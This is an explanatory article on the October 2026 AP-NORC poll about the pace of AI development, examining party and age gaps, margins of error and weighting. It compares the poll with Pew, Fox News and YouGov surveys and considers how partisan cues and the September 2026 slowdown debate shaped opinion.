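# Party and Age Differences in the October 2026 AP-NORC Poll on the Pace of AI

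## What did the AP-NORC poll ask, and how exact are its party and age figures?

On 8 October 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published a national poll on how Americans see the pace of artificial intelligence (AI). The Center is a polling partnership between the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, and NORC at the University of Chicago, a nonpartisan research institution. In the poll, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Adults under 30 were more likely to say so than those aged 60 and older (70% to 60%).

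The interviews took place in late September, about five weeks before the midterm elections. By then, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump was arguing against one because China might gain an advantage. Data centers had become an issue in major races. The AP's story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), describes this background.

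The party gap is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, here 22 percentage points. The age gap is the share of the youngest adults minus the share of the oldest, here 10 points. The evidence for the party gap is much better. AP-NORC published both percentages behind it and the number of interviews in each party, and the gap is more than three times its margin of error. The percentages behind the age gap are second-hand, and that gap is probably not much bigger than its margin of error.

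### How NORC found its respondents

AP-NORC's release *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its AmeriSpeak panel, online and by telephone, from 24 to 28 September 2026. AmeriSpeak is a standing panel of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time.

AmeriSpeak is a probability-based panel, meaning that NORC recruits its members by random selection from the whole population. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for its July poll, NORC starts from a national list that covers about 97% of US households and picks households at random, each with a known chance of selection. It then tries to reach them by mail, email, telephone and home visits. For each monthly poll, it draws a new random sample from the panel and offers those people a small payment. In July, 1,165 people completed the survey, all but 53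 of them on the web.

After the interviews, NORC removes those that were answered carelessly. In July it removed 83 because the respondents had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time, or given the same answer to every question within each grid. It then weights the rest, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote.

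Many commercial polls start instead from an opt-in panel, a group of people who volunteered to take surveys. The Harris Poll (2026) recruited the 1,776 registered voters in its July survey through various web panels of this kind, then weighted them on a longer list of traits that included party and ideology. This weighting can make the volunteers resemble the population on all of those traits, but it can't provide a known chance of selection, which the usual formula for sampling error requires.

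One weakness of random recruitment is that most people decline to take part. In July, 24.9% of the households NORC approached joined the panel, and 29.7% of the panel members it invited finished the poll, for a combined response rate of 7.4%. This low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who decline have similar views on AI to others of the same age, education and voting record, but nobody can check that using the poll's data alone.

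Such a bias seems unlikely to have created the party gap. Democrats who stay out of polls would have to be far calmer about AI than those who take part, or Republicans who stay out far more worried, even after weighting on education and past vote. A smaller bias in the age gap is more plausible. Since nearly everyone answers on the web, the people over 60 in the sample may be more comfortable with technology than those missing from it. If so, the true "too fast" figure for older adults is higher than 60%, and the age gap is narrower than it looks. This is conjecture, but an error of three or four points would remove a third of the age gap and leave most of the party gap.

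### The question and the answers

Respondents chose whether the pace of AI development is "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". In its release, AP-NORC describes the subject as AI technology in the United States, but Ortutay and Sanders don't mention this limit. It may matter a little, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast worldwide could still want their own country to keep up. NORC reversed the order of the answers for half the sample on several other questions in the poll, and probably did so here. This guards against people's tendency to pick the first answer listed.

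Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprint of the AP story, gives the full results: 64% too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The missing 1% is rounding or people who skipped the question. AP-NORC reports the party figures in its release. The AP's reporters wrote only that people under 30 express higher levels of concern than people 60 or older. The figures for those groups, 70% and 60% respectively, come from a report in The Epoch Times, a US newspaper. They agree with the AP's wording, but neither the release nor the AP story contains them.

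The poll's topline, a separate document that lists its questions and overall results, gives the number of Democrats, Republicans and independents NORC interviewed, with a margin of error for each group (AP-NORC, 2026). In the table, a dash marks a figure that does not appear in the release, the AP story or the topline's header.

| Group | "Too fast" | Interviews | Margin (points) | Source of the percentage |
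|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | 2,140 | 2.9 | AP-NORC release |
| Democrats, with leaners | 76% | 1,066 | 4.3 | AP-NORC release |
| Republicans, with leaners | 54% | 669 | 4.7 | AP-NORC release |
| Independents and others | – | 405 | 6.6 | – |
| Adults under 30 | 70% | – | – | The Epoch Times |
| Adults 60 and older | 60% | – | – | The Epoch Times |

At least half of the 46% of Republicans who did not say "too fast" either thought the pace was about right or skipped the question. Only 8% of all adults said "too slow" in September, and Republicans made up 36% of adults in AP-NORC's July poll. Even if everyone who said "too slow" had been a Republican, they would have been about 22% of the party. The realistic share for those two groups is higher than half, since some Democrats and independents must also have said "too slow". The parties differ mainly over whether AI is moving too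 fast or at an acceptable pace.

The same survey included questions on what the government should prioritize in AI and on which party people trust to handle it.

### How far chance could move the figures

A poll of 2,140 people will miss the true figure by some amount because a different sample would have given slightly different answers. The margin of sampling error is the range around a poll figure that reflects this chance variation. Pollsters normally state it at the 95% confidence level, which means that if NORC repeated the poll many times, about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the figure that a survey of the entire population would produce. With a margin of 2.9 points, the range for the 64% who said AI is moving too fast is about 61% to 67%. That range is entirely above 50%, so sampling error does not cast doubt on the finding that a majority of Americans hold this view.

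The textbook formula for the margin, in a simple random sample, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The result is largest when p is one half, so pollsters use that value to quote a single cautious margin for all their questions. For 2,140 people it comes to 2.1 points.

AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points is larger than the textbook margin for a simple random sample because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. For example, if young men are half as common among the respondents as in the population, each one counts double, and a few unusual young men can shift the total more than they should. AP-NORC includes this extra uncertainty in its margins, so readers can calculate the design effect from them. The published margin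 is 1.37 times the textbook one, and variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is 1.37², or about 1.9. The 2,140 interviews are therefore about as precise as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

Some polls lose much less precision to weighting. A Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) poll from 9 to 13 October, which also used a probability-based panel, had 2,545 respondents and a margin of error of 2 points, including design effects. Those figures imply a design effect barely above 1, so Ipsos must have needed only light weighting. AP-NORC's poll had only about a sixth fewer respondents, but its margin was nearly 50% larger. Comparing polls by the number of interviews will therefore often mislead readers about which one is more exact.

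### The party gap

To sort people by party, AP-NORC first asks whether they are a Democrat, a Republican, an independent or none of these. It then asks anyone who does not name a party which one they lean towards. Independents who say they lean towards a party are called leaners, and AP-NORC counts them with that party. In its July topline, AP-NORC (2026) put 37% of adults on the Democratic side, including 9 percentage points of leaners, and 36% on the Republican side, including 10 points of leaners. The other 27% leaned neither way.

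So the 76% and 54% figures each cover a broad group that includes a fair number of leaners, who are reluctant to name a party. If leaners hold milder versions of their party's views, the gap between people who call themselves Democrats and Republicans outright is somewhat wider than 22 points.

The margin for the gap has to combine the uncertainty in both groups. Adding the two margins, 4.3 and 4.7, would give 9.0, and that is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst luck in both groups at the same time and in opposite directions. Different people make up the two groups, so their chance errors are close to independent, and for independent errors the variances add. The margin for the gap is therefore the square root of the summed squares:

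√(4.3² + 4.7²) = √40.6 ≈ 6.4 points

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 22 points, with a margin of error of 6.4 points, or a range of about 16 to 28. Even the low end is a substantial difference. If Democrats and Republicans nationally held the same view, a poll of this size would almost never produce a gap this large, since 22 points is nearly seven times the standard error (the margin of error divided by 1.96).

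This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the published margins assume an even split of opinion and Democrats were far from evenly split. Using the actual percentages reduces the Democratic margin to about 3.7 points and the margin for the gap to about 6. Rounding adds a little uncertainty, since AP-NORC reports whole percentages and the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 21 to 23 points.

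October's larger sample made the party figures more precise than July's. The July poll had 1,165 respondents, and the Center's margins were 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, so any party gap had a margin of about 8 points. The added precision matters more for tracking change than for deciding whether the parties differ. If a later AP-NORC poll of the usual size found a party gap of 15 points, chance alone could explain the apparent 7-point narrowing since October, because the combined margin on the change would be about 10 points.

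The poll supports the party gap more firmly than it supports the popular claim that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. The figure for Republicans is 54%, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, so the range runs from about 49% to 59%. A majority is likely, but the poll does not quite establish it at the usual standard. Ortutay and Sanders were careful to write that about half of Republicans share the worry.

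### The age gap

The same direct calculation isn't possible for age. The header of the September topline lists interview counts and margins for Democrats, Republicans and independents but not for age groups, and AP-NORC's July method statement gives subgroup margins only for the parties. Any margin for the age gap therefore rests on assumptions, and what follows is an illustration.

In July's weighted results, people under 30 were 20% of adults and people aged 60 and older were 32%. If the September interviews had followed those proportions exactly, there would have been about 430 young respondents and 685 older ones. Young adults usually answer surveys less readily than their elders, so 300 and 750 are more cautious guesses. Assume also that the design effect of 1.9 for the whole sample holds within each age group. The margin for the younger group is then 7.8 points, for the older group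 4.9, and for the gap between them

√(7.8² + 4.9²) ≈ 9.2 points

The age gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 9, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1 point to 19. Young adults are probably more likely than older ones to say that AI is moving too fast, but the result is too imprecise to show whether the difference is trivial or about as large as the party gap.

The margin depends on the guessed group sizes. With 430 young and 685 older respondents, it would fall to about 8 points. With only 200 young respondents, it would rise to nearly 11, and the gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The margin also depends on the design effect, which varies a good deal between groups in this poll. The published margins imply a design effect of about 2.1 for Democrats and 1.5 for Republicans. With the original guesses of 300 young and 750 older respondents, the margin would be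 8.2 points if both age groups had a design effect of 1.5, and 9.7 if both had 2.1. Under nearly all of these assumptions, the margin is between 8 and 11 points, close to the size of the gap.

A second reason for caution about the age gap is that reporters naturally write about the differences they notice. Under the main set of assumptions, a poll would show an age gap of 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time even if age made no difference. A gap that large is decent evidence of a real difference if the comparison was chosen in advance. But a survey with dozens of questions, which analysts can split by age, sex, race, education, income and region, will contain several differences of that size by luck. The party gap is so large that this hardly affects it, but the age gap could be one of those chance differences. Other polls that ask about the pace of AI are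 a better test of the age gap than further arithmetic on this one.

Even the claim that party divides Americans more than age does on this question is less firm than the headline figures suggest. The party gap is 12 points larger than the age gap, and the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points if the two gaps are treated, for simplicity, as coming from separate samples.

### Did NORC interview extra people from some group?

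Since 2017 most of AP-NORC's monthly polls have had between 1,050 and 1,300 respondents. The September poll had 2,140, so it may have included an oversample, in which pollsters interview more members of a small group than a random draw would yield so that they can report on that group separately. They then use weights to bring the group back to its true share. An oversample of young adults would have made the age figures more exact than the illustration above suggests. With 600 respondents under 30, the margin of error for the age gap would be a little over 7 points.

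AP-NORC discloses when it oversamples a group. Its June poll had 3,040 respondents, and in the topline AP-NORC (2026) lists separate results for 1,022 Jewish adults. In the June method statement, AP-NORC (2026) explains that it weighted Jewish adults to their actual share of the population. The September topline's header lists only all adults and the three party categories, and there is no mention of an oversample in the method note at the end of the AP story. The Center may simply have bought a bigger sample ahead of the midterms.

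However, the raw counts include an unexplained surplus of Democrats. Half of the people NORC interviewed in September (1,066 of 2,140) were Democrats or Democratic leaners, although that group made up only 37% of adults in July's weighted figures. The Center's large April poll also had a surplus, with 1,198 Democrats among 2,596 respondents, or 46% (AP-NORC, 2026). But the surplus was larger in September, and the design effect among Democrats was also higher, at about 2.1 compared with 1.8 in April. Extra interviews with a group that leans Democratic would produce this pattern, as would Democrats being unusually willing to respond that month.

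NORC interviewed about 400 more Democrats than Republicans, but this imbalance does not distort the party gap. The gap compares the share of Democrats who say "too fast" with the share of Republicans who do, and having more Democrats in the sample does not raise the share among them. Too many Democrats would raise the total share saying "too fast", and NORC's weights are meant to prevent that. The imbalance does reduce precision, because the margin of error for Democrats is only 0.4 points smaller than for Republicans despite the extra interviews.

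### Independents, the middle-aged and party within age

The release and the AP story give no results on the pace of AI for independents or for anyone between 30 and 59. Readers can estimate those results roughly from the overall figure, because it is a weighted average of the groups.

If party shares in September were the same as in July (37% Democratic, 36% Republican, 27% neither), Democrats contribute 28.1 points to the total of 64 (76% of 37) and Republicans contribute 19.4. Independents must then supply the remaining 16.4 points, which means about 61% of them said "too fast". Rounding alone could move this estimate by three points, and a shift in party shares could move it further. Independents also have a sampling margin of 6.6 points. The estimate still suggests that independents stand somewhere between the parties, perhaps a little nearer to Republicans.

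The same method works for age. Using July's age shares, adults under 30 contribute 14 points to the overall "too fast" figure, and those 60 and older contribute 19.2. That leaves nearly 31 points for the people in between, who are a little under half of all adults, so about 65% of them must have said "too fast". This is midway between the 70% for the youngest group and the 60% for the oldest, as a steady decline with age would produce, which gives the second-hand percentages some credibility. But it averages two groups that AP-NORC normally reports separately, people aged 30 to 44 and people aged 45 to 59. The average would be the same if the younger of these groups matched the under-30s and the older matched those 60 and older, or the reverse.

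The missing breakdown of party within each age group matters more for interpreting the age gap. If young adults are more Democratic than older ones, some of the age gap could be due to party. Statisticians call this a composition effect, a difference between two groups that arises because they contain different mixes of other groups. The party figures put a rough limit on its size. If 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast" at every age, each 10 points of a group's membership that moved from Republican to Democratic would raise its "too fast" share by 2.2 points. If the under-30s had 15 points more Democrats and 15 points fewer Republicans than the over-60s, party alone would create an age gap of about 3 points. To create the full 10-point gap, both differences would have to be about 45 points, which is implausible.

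If the true age gap is 10 points, party mix explains less than half of it, and something about age itself explains the rest. If the gap is nearer 3 points, party mix could explain all of it. The poll cannot show which is true, and a fuller table would be of limited help. Suppose again that NORC interviewed 300 people under 30, and that Republicans were as common among them as in the whole sample. The estimate for young Republicans would then rest on about 94 interviews, with a margin of error of 14 points.

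## When did Democrats become more wary of AI than Republicans?

Democrats became the warier party during 2025. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were clearly more likely to say that AI worried them, and in June 2025 the parties were level. By December, Democrats were more likely to want AI developed slowly, and in polls since then on the pace of AI, they have been more likely than Republicans to say it is moving "too fast." Their confidence in the US government's handling of AI had already fallen below Republicans' by March 2025.

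The gap between the parties probably widened during 2026, mainly because Republicans became less worried, but it is harder to say by how much. The polling company YouGov found a gap of 5 points around 1 June and 12 points in late July, and AP-NORC found 22 points in September. AP-NORC and YouGov asked different questions of different populations, so the true change is probably smaller than those three figures suggest.

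### Concern about AI in daily life

The longest series comes from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Republican share was 50% in June 2025, down 9 points since 2023, which implies about 59% in 2023. Both groups include people who lean toward the party. Republicans were therefore more likely to give this answer by 13 points in 2023, and Democrats by 1 point in 2025. Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, puts the Republican lead at about 15 points in both 2021 and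 2023. That is close to Pew's figure for 2023, and it implies that about 46% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2021.

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by a similar amount in both parties, so the gap barely changed. After 2023, concern fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 points among Democrats, changing the gap by 14 points. These movements nearly cancelled out in the national total, which was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

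Pew interviewed its panel entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed some people by telephone. This change in method is unlikely to explain the result, since it would normally shift both parties' answers in the same direction.

Pew asked the question again from 22 to 28 June 2026 and found 52% of adults more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age but not by party, so Pew's published figures do not show whether Democrats have become more concerned than Republicans. The overall share rose by only 2 points in a year, so a large Democratic lead would require Republican concern to have kept falling.

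### Confidence in the government and in AI companies

Pew's surveys of trust show a sharper reversal. From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its American Trends Panel, which is probability-based like AP-NORC's. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those from 2024, again counting leaners with their party.

In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the Republican share had fallen 9 points to 61%, while the Democratic share had risen 20 points to 74%. The Democratic share therefore went from 16 points below the Republican share to 13 points above it.

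Republicans' and Democrats' views of companies also diverged. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats felt that way. The national total was 59% in both years, according to the table in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

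These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.2. If the February survey had a similar design effect and nearly half its respondents sided with each party, the margin of error for the party gap was about 3 points.

In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans had little or no trust in the United States. This suggests that Democrats became the less trusting party between 2024 and March 2025, a period in which the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Pew's wording differs from that of the 2024 and 2026 questions, so the 18-point gap does not show that the parties were further apart in 2025 than in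 2026. In June 2025, the two parties were still equally concerned about AI in daily life.

Trust in regulators only partly measures wariness about AI. In the same March survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate the technology, compared with a third of Republicans, which means that many Democrats doubted their own government rather than regulation in general. The question about companies is more closely related to views on pace, because people who distrust AI developers have a reason to want them to slow down.

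Pew also asked about the pace of AI in February 2026, and 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Gottfried and colleagues do not break these results down by party.

### The pace of AI in Fox News and YouGov polls

In November 2025, Tech Brew described concern about AI as a rare point of agreement between the parties. A month later, a Fox News poll found a difference between them. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conduct Fox's polls, interviewing registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file by telephone or online.

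In the December poll, 1,001 voters chose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities of all groups chose it, but Democrats did so more often than Republicans. The same poll found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The rise was 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. Unless the mix of voters changed a great deal, the rise among Republicans must have been smaller than 7 points. Fox's series therefore matches Pew's in showing that worry grew faster among Democrats than among Republicans over those two years.

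In January 2026, Fox asked 1,005 voters how quickly the use of AI was growing in the United States. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% said too quickly, 33% said at the right pace and 6% said too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (Fox News, 2026). Neither Fox story gives the percentages for each party, so the two polls show which party was more wary but not by how much.

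YouGov, which polls for The Economist, has asked about the pace of AI more often. Each of its polls from May to July 2026 had 1,549 to 1,604 respondents, all adult citizens from its opt-in panel.

In three polls, YouGov (2026) found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. The gap was 9 points from 9 to 11 May (77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans), 5 points from 29 May to 1 June (71% and 66%) and 12 points from 25 to 27 July (68% and 56%). Among independents, the share was 69% in the first poll, 59% in the second and 65% in the third.

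These gaps are less precise than AP-NORC's. YouGov puts the margin of error for its whole July sample at 3.3 points and weights the sample so that 31% are Democrats and 33% Republicans. If the party groups had those shares of the interviews and the same design effect as the full sample, the margin of error for the gap was about 8 points in July and about the same in the other two polls. The 5-point gap around 1 June could easily be chance, the 9-point gap in May only just exceeds the margin, and the 12-point gap in July is unlikely to be chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater because YouGov's panel is opt-in.

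YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll. AP-NORC's interviews began three days after that poll ended and appear to be the latest reading of the pace question by party. No pollster seems to have published one from October, November or the first days of December.

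The table keeps each question separate. A dash means that the pollster's story gives the direction of the gap but no figures.

| Survey | Population | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2021 | Adults | More concerned than excited | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| Pew, 2023 | Adults | More concerned than excited | 46% | about 59% | −13 |
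| Pew, June 2025 | Adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Pew, 2024 | Adults | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| Pew, February 2026 | Adults | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Pew, 2024 | Adults | Little or no confidence in AI companies | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Pew, February 2026 | Adults | Little or no confidence in AI companies | 65% | 53% | +12 |
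| Pew, March 2025 | Adults | Little or no trust in the US to regulate AI | 56% | 38% | +18 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully | – | – | Democrats higher |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Registered voters | Use of AI moving too quickly | – | – | Democrats higher |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Adult citizens | Moving too fast (no "don't know" option) | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Adult citizens | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
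| YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | Adult citizens | Advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | +12 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Registered voters | Risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Adults | Developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

### Why the gaps are hard to compare

YouGov changed its question between May and June. In May, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked how people felt about the pace of AI's advance and offered three answers, with no "don't know" option. Three weeks later, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly and included a "don't know" option, which 12% chose. The overall share saying AI was advancing too fast fell from 71% to 65%, and the party gap fell from 9 points to 5.

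Most of the apparent fall among Democrats probably came from the new option. In the June poll, 71% of Democrats said "too quickly" and 20% said "about the right pace". If about 1% said "too slowly", as in the whole sample, 8% didn't know. The same calculation gives about 5% for Republicans. Among those with an opinion, about 77% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans said "too quickly", almost exactly the May figures. The match is poorer for independents, about a fifth of whom didn't know. Among independents with an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", compared with 69% of all independents in May.

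So an option for the undecided lowers the "too fast" figure in both parties, and it can narrow the gap by a few points if more Democrats than Republicans choose it. Even more people chose it in Pew's February survey, where 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's poll, only 1% of adults gave none of the three answers, so Pew's total of 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are less alike than they look. Leaving out the undecided would raise Pew's figure to 75%. The change between YouGov's May and June polls suggests that half of the undecided would have said "too quickly" if Pew had made them choose, which would have raised its figure to about 71%.

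AP-NORC's gap might have been even wider if it had treated leaners as YouGov appears to. YouGov's weights leave 36% of its sample outside the two parties, compared with 27% of adults in AP-NORC's July poll, which suggests that YouGov counts most leaners as independents. Its party figures therefore describe people who readily name a party. In AP-NORC's polls, about a quarter of each party group are leaners. If the gap among leaners was only 10 points in September, the gap among the rest of each group was about 26.

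Differences in who was polled also complicate the comparison. Fox interviews only registered voters, and Economist/YouGov (2026) switched from adult citizens to registered voters for its September poll. Registered voters tend to follow politics more closely than people who aren't registered, so they are more likely to know where their party stands, and a poll of them will usually show a somewhat larger party gap than a poll of all adults. None of these pollsters has published results on the pace question by party for both populations, so the size of the effect is a guess.

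The effect of YouGov's opt-in panel is even less certain. If its volunteers are unusually comfortable with technology, the "too fast" figure would be lower in both parties, but the gap between the parties would change only if this were more true of one party's volunteers than the other's. YouGov and AP-NORC both weight their samples on the 2024 presidential vote, so an excess of one candidate's voters is unlikely to explain any difference between the two polls.

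The size of the party gap depends more on the subject of the question than on any of this. In YouGov's May poll, the same respondents answered three questions in the same week. The gap was 9 points on pace, 13 points on pessimism about the long-term impact of AI (59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans), and 17 points on whether AI was very unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone (48% and 31%). The 24-point gap on "very serious" risks in September is larger still, but without an earlier reading of that question it is impossible to tell how much of it is new.

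### Did the gap widen during 2026?

The best evidence comes from YouGov's polls of early June and late July, which sampled the same population. The wording also appears to be the same, since 11% of the July sample gave none of the three answers on pace, about as many as said "don't know" in June. The gap between the parties grew by 7 points, but the margin of error on that change is about 11 points, so the widening could be chance.

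Between the two polls, the share of Republicans saying "too quickly" fell by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, while the share of Democrats fell by 3. A 10-point fall would be unlikely to occur by chance if the plan had been to test Republicans alone. But with three party groups to choose from, at least one would move this much about one time in twenty even if nobody's views had changed. The polls are reasonable evidence that Republicans became less worried over the summer, but weak evidence of any change among Democrats.

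AP-NORC's September figures fit this pattern. If each party had the same share of undecided people in July as in June, about 74% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans with an opinion would have said "too quickly" in YouGov's July poll. AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September. The gap between the parties is 22 points in AP-NORC's poll and 15 in the adjusted YouGov figures, but that 7-point difference is within the margin of error of about 10 points.

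Chance is unlikely to explain the change since spring. After the same adjustment, the gap in YouGov's May and June polls averages about 8 points. AP-NORC's gap is about 14 points wider, and the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. Either opinion changed between spring and September, or something about AP-NORC's poll produces wider gaps. One possible cause is the wording, because AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States and YouGov asked about AI in general. That difference may matter most to Republicans who think of a race with China. AP-NORC doesn't compare its September result with an earlier poll of its own, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

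Both explanations are probably partly right. A rise in the party gap from about 8 points in May to between 15 and 20 in September would fit all the pace polls reasonably well. Comparing YouGov's published June figure with AP-NORC's would overstate the rise, from 5 points to 22, because the "don't know" option lowered YouGov's figure.

Some of the widening may also come from people who changed parties without changing their views on AI. Suppose that one Republican in ten stopped identifying with the party between June and July, and that all of them thought AI was moving too fast. The share saying so among the remaining Republicans would fall from 66% to 62%, even if nobody had changed their mind. The share among independents would rise, as it did in YouGov's polls (from 59% to 65%). It is implausible that so many people left the party in two months, and even that would explain less than half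 of the Republican fall. But smaller shifts could add up over a year or more. YouGov could check this by grouping respondents by the party they named around the time of the November 2024 election, which it has on record. Later changes of party would then not affect the gap.

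## Why are Democrats more likely than Republicans to say AI is too fast?

The change of president in January 2025 is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Republicans gained a leader who promotes fast AI development. They also came to trust the federal government more, while Democrats lost much of their trust in the government that would have to control the technology. Either change could have pushed the parties apart as polls show, and nobody seems to have run an experiment to separate their effects.

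Democrats also worry more than Republicans about corporate power and the environment. Those differences are older than the party gap on AI, so they can't by themselves explain why Republicans were more wary of AI than Democrats in 2023. Differences in gender and education probably account for about 3 points of the 22-point party gap in AP-NORC's September poll.

President Trump opposes slowing AI down, but 54% of Republicans said "too fast", and any explanation based on his influence has to account for them. Many of them probably didn't know his position, and others could agree with him about China and still think AI is moving too fast.

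### How party cues shape opinion

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that its supporters use to form an opinion. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people don't hold a settled view on each issue. They take in arguments from politicians and the news, and reject those that conflict with their loyalties if they notice the conflict. They answer poll questions from whatever comes to mind. People who follow politics closely take in more of these arguments and are better at recognizing which side each one comes from. Attentive people in both parties tend to move together when their leaders agree, but they split the most when their leaders disagree.

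In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people several times to test whether voters choose leaders who share their policy views or adopt the views of leaders they already support. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Few voters who learned the candidates' positions on this switched to the candidate they agreed with. More often, they adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

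If this theory holds for AI, the party gap should grow once leaders publicly take different positions, and it should be widest among people who follow politics. Republicans who know that Trump opposes a slowdown should be less likely to say AI is moving "too fast" than those who don't know this.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

The calls for a slowdown came from inside the AI industry. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow AI progress. He warned that humans could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's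 CEO, Sam Altman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, agreed with his concerns the same day.

Trump replied on Sunday that the warnings were exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces" for them, and said the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins." The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told Amodei and Altman that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

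Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction three days earlier, as Stanciuc notes. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the United States can win by regulating very little. But his message was not entirely clear, because on Sunday he also said "we can put guardrails" on AI, and then, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), insisted he wasn't playing down the risk.

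NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, the day before Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, so the accord can't have affected AP-NORC's figures. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and create board committees to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). CBS News also covered the signing in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

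The debate could have affected responses, since the interviews began 11 days after Trump's remarks in Ireland. But the timing suggests that it explains only a small part of the party gap. The share of Democrats saying "too fast" was already high in YouGov's May poll, at 77%, almost the same as AP-NORC's 76% in September. The calls for a slowdown also came from executives, who may have had little influence on Democrats, since 65% of Democrats had told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in AI companies.

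Among Republicans with an opinion, the share saying AI was moving too fast fell from about 69% in early June to 59% in late July in YouGov's polls, and AP-NORC found 54% in September. Two-thirds of that 15-point fall came before the September debate, so if cues caused the fall, earlier cues must have caused most of it. Trump had been sending such cues for some time. His AI policy blueprint focused on deregulation and building infrastructure, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

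### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could test the cue theory directly. A pollster would tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents that Trump opposes slowing AI development, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone about the pace of AI. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between their answers larger than sampling error would show the effect of the cue.

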